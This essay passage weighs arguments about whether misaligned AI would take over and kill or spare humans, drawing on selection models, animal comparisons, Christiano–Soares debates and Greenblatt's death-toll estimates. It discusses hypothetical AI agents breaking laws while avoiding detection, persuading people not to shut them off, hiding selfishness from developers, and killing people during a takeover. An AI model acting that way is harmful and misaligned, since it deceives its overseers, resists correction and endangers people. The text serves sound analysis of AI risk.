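*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates the process with a story. Companies give their AI agents goals such as designing a car, along with rules such as "don't break the law". Some less scrupulous firms weaken this rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents have more ways to succeed, so they tend to do better, and rivals copy them. After months without an obvious mistake, managers stop checking the agents' work and let them run bank accounts and hire staff. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off last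 longer than agents that don't.

A small advantage could be enough. Suppose 1 percent of agents follow the weaker rule, and that firms make 5 percent more copies of them in each generation than of the others. The ratio of unscrupulous agents to scrupulous ones then grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, and they become the majority after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.05} \approx 94$$

generations. With four generations a year that would take more than 23 years, but with one a day it would take about three months. Hendrycks expects AIs that develop other AIs to make the generations very short. In his view, even developers who built altruistic AIs wouldn't solve the problem, because other developers' selfish ones would outcompete them.

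### Breeders and customers

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, reply to Hendrycks by comparing AIs to domesticated animals. They accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AIs meet that standard, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

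They add that AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because companies borrow ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier products, and can redesign a system in one large step. These differences matter less to Hendrycks's argument than who chooses, because a trait can spread through borrowing as well as through inheritance.

Hendrycks would say that competition leaves people no choice, since a firm that insists on scrupulous agents will lose business. Boudry and Friederich point to competitive industries that became safer. Flying became much safer even though airlines competed for customers, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions that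 competition would erode its standards.

Both examples depend on regulators and customers being able to recognise failure. A crash is hard to hide, but an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught" will look like a law-abiding one until somebody catches it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it is more opaque and has many more uses. They compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might want AIs that are good at killing.

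An AI that understood what its developers were selecting for could hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to do this would already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. Their reply to Hendrycks is correct, but the motive might come from something other than selection, such as instrumental reasoning.

So domestication is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish AIs. Whether competition does produce them depends on what buyers reward and what they can detect. The answer also fails if people lose control of which AIs get copied. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. They think AIs that can evolve might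 become dangerous well before they reach human-level intelligence. Boudry considers the ecosystem scenario more distant than they do, but supports their proposal to ban releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

### When would selection favour helping people?

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao model how selection would act on AIs that depended on people for repairs. The model has families of AIs that share the same weights and hardware. An AI can spend all its resources on making more copies of itself, or give up a fraction $c$ of those resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned, though the model contains no goals or intentions, only actions that may or may not help people.

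In each generation, a failure hits every AI in a family at once with probability $p$. People then restore some of the AIs and try to choose those that have been helpful. Helping leaves an AI with fewer copies in normal times but makes it more likely to be restored after a failure. Because the whole family fails together, a family that never helps risks being almost wiped out, so some helpful behaviour works like insurance.

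Let $s$ be the probability that people restore a helpful AI, and $1-s$ the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let $h$ be the family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If people offer repairs but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. (It also can't exceed 1.) With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping, the results are:

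| How accurately people choose ($s$) | The family's ability to restore itself ($h$) | Helpful share favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |

If people choose at random which AIs to support, selection never favours helping people, however much the AIs need them. Helpful behaviour that makes people richer benefits every AI family, including those that contributed nothing. So AIs' dependence on people isn't enough to make them treat people well. People also have to direct their support to the AIs that help.

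Paying AIs in normal times works much better than repairing them after failures. If people also give the AIs they favour a reward worth a fraction $B$ of normal output, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy of choice in place of relatedness. When people choose with 90 percent accuracy and helping costs 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough.

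Lo and Zhao also describe how the arrangement could break down. AIs might find it easier to repair themselves than to earn human help. Their numbers might grow until each received too little help to matter. People might stop checking which AIs are helpful, since checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. If people judge helpfulness badly, harsh penalties for unhelpful AIs may also backfire by favouring AIs that only look helpful.

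People might not survive even if AIs are somewhat helpful. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only when the failures occurred, and people came out ahead in 52 percent of runs. That figure isn't a forecast, because the model's assumptions build in the possibility of a bad ending. It assumes that unhelpful AIs harm people, and that the harm grows as AIs become more numerous relative to people. The model is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on.

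In the model, AIs that can't restore themselves at all never drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, people can repair less, so the next failures destroy more of the AIs and the population recovers. This protection holds only while AIs need people to keep them running, and the AI in the "AI 2027" scenario no longer needs people by the time it kills anyone.

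## What does human treatment of other species show?

An AI has a reason to keep people alive as long as it needs them for repairs. To imagine what might happen afterwards, people on both sides of the argument look at how humans treat animals, because humans are the only known species with overwhelming power over others.

### Gorillas, ants, horses and chickens

The gorilla comparison, which Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem", is about dependence. Even gorillas that are guarded devotedly depend on people, because they cannot make their guards stay.

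People can harm other species out of indifference. Stephen Hawking imagined somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it is in the valley. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, asks how much people worry about a hornet nest they destroy, though he doesn't expect AI to exterminate people.

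Horses pulled ploughs, cabs and guns for centuries, but lost their usefulness when engines could do the work more cheaply. Chickens are more useful to people than ever, but people use them without regard for their welfare. People kill more than 70 billion a year for meat, mostly at about six weeks old. In one comparison, a 2005 meat breed weighed over four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed.

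These comparisons suggest very different futures for humans. There are around 20 quadrillion ants by one estimate, so flooding an anthill doesn't endanger ants as a whole. Chickens aren't at risk of extinction either, though nobody would choose to live as they do. The comparisons with gorillas and horses give some support to the argument that humans would go extinct, but those with ants and chickens give very little.

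### The record in numbers

Humans make up about 36 percent of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The estimates for wild animals are rough, but Our World in Data is confident that wild mammals' share is far below 10 percent. Poultry also seem to outweigh wild birds, whose estimated share of the weight of all birds ranges from 14 to 44 percent.

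Most of this change is recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to Weizmann USA's *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes*. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today.

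Extinctions are much rarer than these losses suggest. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. That is around 1 percent of known vertebrate species, though many extinctions probably went unrecorded. Greenspoon's team found that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, while only about 2 percent of their species have died out. If an AI treated people as people treated whales, it could kill billions without causing human extinction.

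Many more species are at risk. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed 48,646 threatened species among the roughly 172,600 it had assessed. That 28 percent isn't a reliable estimate for all species, because researchers have assessed some groups much more thoroughly than others.

Gorilla populations have fared very differently from one another. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that there were about 360,000 western gorillas, most of them outside protected areas, and that their number was falling by 2.7 percent a year. At that rate the population would halve in about 25 years. But mountain gorillas in the Virunga range, where rangers and vets look after them, increased from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in the 2015–16 census. Tourists pay 1,500 dollars for a permit to see mountain gorillas in Rwanda.

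The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from a peak of about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bred fewer replacements and sold many of their animals for slaughter. That fits the drop of more than 80 percent that Yudkowsky and Soares cite on their book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* But the number of American horses later rose, to between 6 and 7 million in 2023, although hardly anyone needs a horse for work. People ride them, race them and enjoy their company.

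### What people spend on animals

Conservation spending gives a rough measure of human concern for wild species. In *Financing Nature* (2020), Andrew Deutz and colleagues put this spending at 124 to 143 billion dollars for 2019, or about 0.15 percent of the world's economic output. They estimated that governments spent two to four times as much on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that harm wildlife. Americans alone now spend about 150 billion dollars a year on their pets.

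Conservation spending is small, but it has had results. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, and that the extinction rate would have been roughly three to four times higher without it. The humpback whales of the western South Atlantic have recovered from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000. White-tailed deer have also recovered in North America, but Daily Maverick notes that such gains are minor next to the losses of elephants, bison and big cats.

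Concern for individual animals has widened too. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822, and in 2022 it extended its formal recognition of animal sentience to octopuses, crabs and lobsters. Some people now hold that species have value in themselves, which would give people a duty not to cause extinctions, even of species that aren't useful to them. But factory farming also grew up during those two centuries, and most people who dislike cruelty to animals still buy the cheap chicken it produces.

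### Why are there still monkeys?

Transformer's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* faults Yudkowsky and Soares for not explaining why humans haven't eliminated monkeys, even though doing so might serve human aims better. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and argued that the few people who tried to protect monkeys have mostly lost to those who wanted timber and farmland.

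Humans never decided to keep most monkeys around. Many survive because they live in forests that no one has yet found worth clearing. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that even fewer horses would be left if someone had sold artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. An AI with better technology than ours would have more ways to replace people, and more uses for the land they live on.

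But growing human power hasn't always made things worse for animals. The countries that cleared their forests first have since let some forest grow back, and governments now protect about 17 percent of the world's land. Rich people can afford to leave animals alone, and many want to. This is encouraging only if the more powerful side cares about the weaker one at all, so it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that human survival would depend on whether an AI cared about people.

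Unlike monkeys, people could threaten a superintelligence by building a rival, as Soares stresses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Gorillas, ants, horses and chickens pose no comparable threat to humans, so the closest comparison is with animals that people saw as enemies. Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. People seem most at risk of being killed as a threat during an AI takeover and just after it, before the AI can monitor them easily.

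### Would an AI have any sympathy?

People's sympathy for animals seems to depend partly on resemblance. Aurélien Miralles and colleagues (2019) showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of organisms and asked which they would rather save, or whose feelings they could understand better. The more distantly a species was related to humans, the less sympathy people tended to have for it, perhaps because distant relatives look less like us. An AI has no evolutionary relatives, so if sympathy depends on this kind of instinct, an AI might have no sympathy for people.

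Attitudes toward animals have changed much faster than genes, so instinct can't be the whole explanation. Within a few decades, many countries went from hunting whales to protecting them. Culture can also teach people to care less. When Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine whether they would save people or animals, the children put humans first much less firmly than adults did. Many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's, apparently because they had not yet learned the adult ranking.

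An AI trained on human writing learns from texts that argue for protecting some animals, such as whales, and from texts that treat others, such as chickens, as food. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, found that language models could recognise statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned them. When asked to write about harming animals, models often made excuses for harm to farmed species but refused to do so for others. In this respect, the models had learned human attitudes fairly closely, including their inconsistencies.

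In a more worrying result, the models seemed to weigh mental ability more heavily than species. When the researchers described an animal as more capable than a particular human, the models tended to save the animal. A superintelligence that ranked lives this way would put itself above people. The researchers call this interpretation tentative, and a model's answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what it would do.

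Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including artificial ones. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they argue that most possible minds don't share this concern, and that an AI without it would probably leave no room for other civilisations. This is another counting argument, but a model trained on human writing is more likely than a random mind to end up with some human-like concern. It is less clear whether that concern would survive later training and be strong enough to matter.

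### Is slight kindness enough?

Even very weak concern for people might lead an AI to spare them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Paul Christiano, who has argued this point with Soares at length, estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from speed. To keep Earth habitable, an AI would have to build its factories more carefully, which Christiano guesses would delay it by about a month.

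A month matters to an AI that wants distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying them out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would cost

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{5 \text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{60 \text{ billion}}$$

of everything the AI could ever reach. Leaving Earth its sunlight would also be cheap, since the planet catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that put even a billionth of its total concern into keeping people alive would therefore spare them, unless something else in it pulled the other way.

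Christiano thinks humans are much kinder than that. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on animals, on strangers and on gods that other people don't believe in. The 0.15 percent that goes to conservation is more than a million times larger than a billionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than they are.

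Soares replies that there are many ways to care slightly about weaker beings, and few of them give those beings what they want. A slightly kind AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. It might want to satisfy a baby's preferences, but then have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same money could turn the fish into wiser creatures that understood friendship. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise redesign it to end wild animals' suffering. By the same reasoning, an AI that liked people might replace them with something it liked better.

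Christiano answers that most people who tried to help some creatures would try something else if they learned that the creatures hated the idea. Nobody needs a complete theory of another being's interests to see that it doesn't want to die. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat toward the view that an AI with unintended goals would keep existing people alive and change them, but he still doubted that they would like the result.

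People have shown both kinds of care toward animals. Conservationists mostly try to leave gorillas as they are, which is how Christiano expects kindness to work. But people who liked having wolves around turned them into dogs, including bulldogs that struggle to breathe, and many bulldog owners love their dogs. It is also easier for people to leave wild animals alone when they don't live with them.

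Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the origins of human kindness imply for AI. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that may have made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place, and he thinks machines are very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness doesn't seem to depend on a rare coincidence. Influences such as training on human writing and rewards for treating people well could encourage kindness in AIs.

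He takes one counterargument seriously. Natural selection shaped people's kindness before they were intelligent enough to see when it worked against them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered an AI's training score, the training could eventually remove it. This would be a danger mainly if developers trained AIs on tasks that rewarded ruthlessness.

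Christiano's argument seems strong enough to rule out near-certainty that an AI would kill everyone. It is weakest when sparing people would take more than a small sacrifice. Humans spend a good deal on animals but have still destroyed most of the wild ones, because people badly wanted the land they lived on. An AI at war with another AI might face a similar choice, since delaying a few days to spare people could lose it the war. The same delay would hardly matter to a single AI in charge of everything. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover.

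### Estimates of the death toll

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He also counts people as killed if they are drastically changed without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as death.

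He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because some other power, such as aliens, might reward them for it. A slight motive might not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, caught up in competition, or never get around to it, as people often neglect things that matter to them only slightly. Allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everybody at 15 percent.

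An AI might also want to kill people for its own sake, or to alter them beyond recognition. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of causing mass deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. He then considers the fighting itself. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, and gives it a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Simply adding the three chances of extinction gives

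$$15\% + 4\% + (85\% \times 5\%) \approx 23\%$$

which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which accounts for the rest of the expected deaths.

Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AIs would have even a slight motive to keep humans alive at 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. With the reader's figure, extinction becomes much more likely than not. Nobody has data that could settle which estimate is closer.

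Greenblatt also doesn't think that whether 25 or 90 percent of people would die should change what anyone does now. Where people survived, they would still have permanently lost control of their future, like gorillas in a well-run park.

### Could people pay their way?

An AI with no kindness toward people might still let them survive if it gained from trading with them. The economic theorem of comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

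| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both get what they wanted with less work than if they hadn't traded.

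The blogger Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. Computing power would be limited, so its owners would use it where it earned the most and leave other work to people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes him as calling this outcome "possible — perhaps even likely". *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that the principle doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages that anybody could live on.

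The theorem also takes both partners' existence for granted. Freedonia never asks what else it could do with Sylvania's land. As Yudkowsky points out, it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. If $v$ is what a partner's work is worth to the stronger side, and $k$ is what the stronger side could make with the resources that keep the partner alive, trade protects the partner only when

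$$v > k$$

Feeding one person, whose body runs on about 100 watts, takes about a fifth of a hectare of cropland. Covered in solar panels, the same land would supply roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten of today's most powerful AI chips. Once ten chips could do more useful work than a person, and the AI had no other land it could use more easily, it would gain by replacing the field with panels.

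Today, however, people own the fields, and the law stops anyone from taking them. People could also own AIs and live on the profits, whereas horses never owned engines. Those protections last only as long as AIs obey the law or people can enforce it. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who found it more profitable to take Native Americans' land than to trade with them.

Stock thinks AI would have little reason to want people gone. He says it does best in a cold vacuum, and that people are already building its power stations and mining its minerals for very little in return. He may be right about the near future, but he also expects AIs to spend the next century learning to do everything people do. AIs could then replace people, as machines replaced the horses that were indispensable in 1900.

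### Talking to ants

Humans don't trade with ants, and people sometimes cite this to dismiss the idea that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans. Katja Grace thinks the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops against other insects, or leaving the kitchen when asked. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which she prices at around three dollars, and she estimates that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for five dollars. But people can't explain the job to ants or agree on the pay, whereas an AI could do both with people.

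Something close to what she suggests happens in northern Mozambique, where wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees, take the honey and leave the wax for the birds. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that a special call, which local honey hunters learn from their fathers, raised the chance of finding a nest from about 17 to 54 percent. So people do cooperate with wild animals when the two can communicate.

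But in many parts of Africa the custom has died out as people have turned to beekeeping or shop-bought sugar. People could still have called the birds, and the birds could still have done the job, but people had found an easier way to get something sweet. Yudkowsky makes this objection to Grace. He thinks trade with ants would also require that nobody could build a replacement that did the same work with fewer resources, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to build one for anything people can offer.

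Grace accepts that people might eventually have no skill an AI lacked, but she doubts it would happen quickly. She also points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way, which may take the stronger side less effort than killing it. An agreement like that could save lives during a takeover. It wouldn't help much if the AI wanted the whole planet, because people would have nowhere to go.

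### The baby and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby has this control because its mother finds its crying hard to bear and its company rewarding. Hinton suggested giving AIs something like maternal instincts. He argued that a superintelligent mother wouldn't want to get rid of these instincts, because she wouldn't want her children to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

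The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her worry is reasonable, because a baby controls very little. People might also remain dependent on a superintelligence for ever, whereas babies grow up.

Hinton's example counters the claim that greater intelligence always leads to domination. It doesn't show that a caring superintelligence is likely, because a long history of natural selection shaped mothers to care for children who share their genes. Even so, their care isn't unconditional, as infanticide among the Ayoreo shows.

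Parental care can also go to the wrong recipient. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the young cuckoo pushes out the warblers' eggs or chicks. It then begs with a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their size. If developers managed to train an AI to respond to human need, they would have to find out whether it cared about people or only about the signs of need it had learned to recognise.
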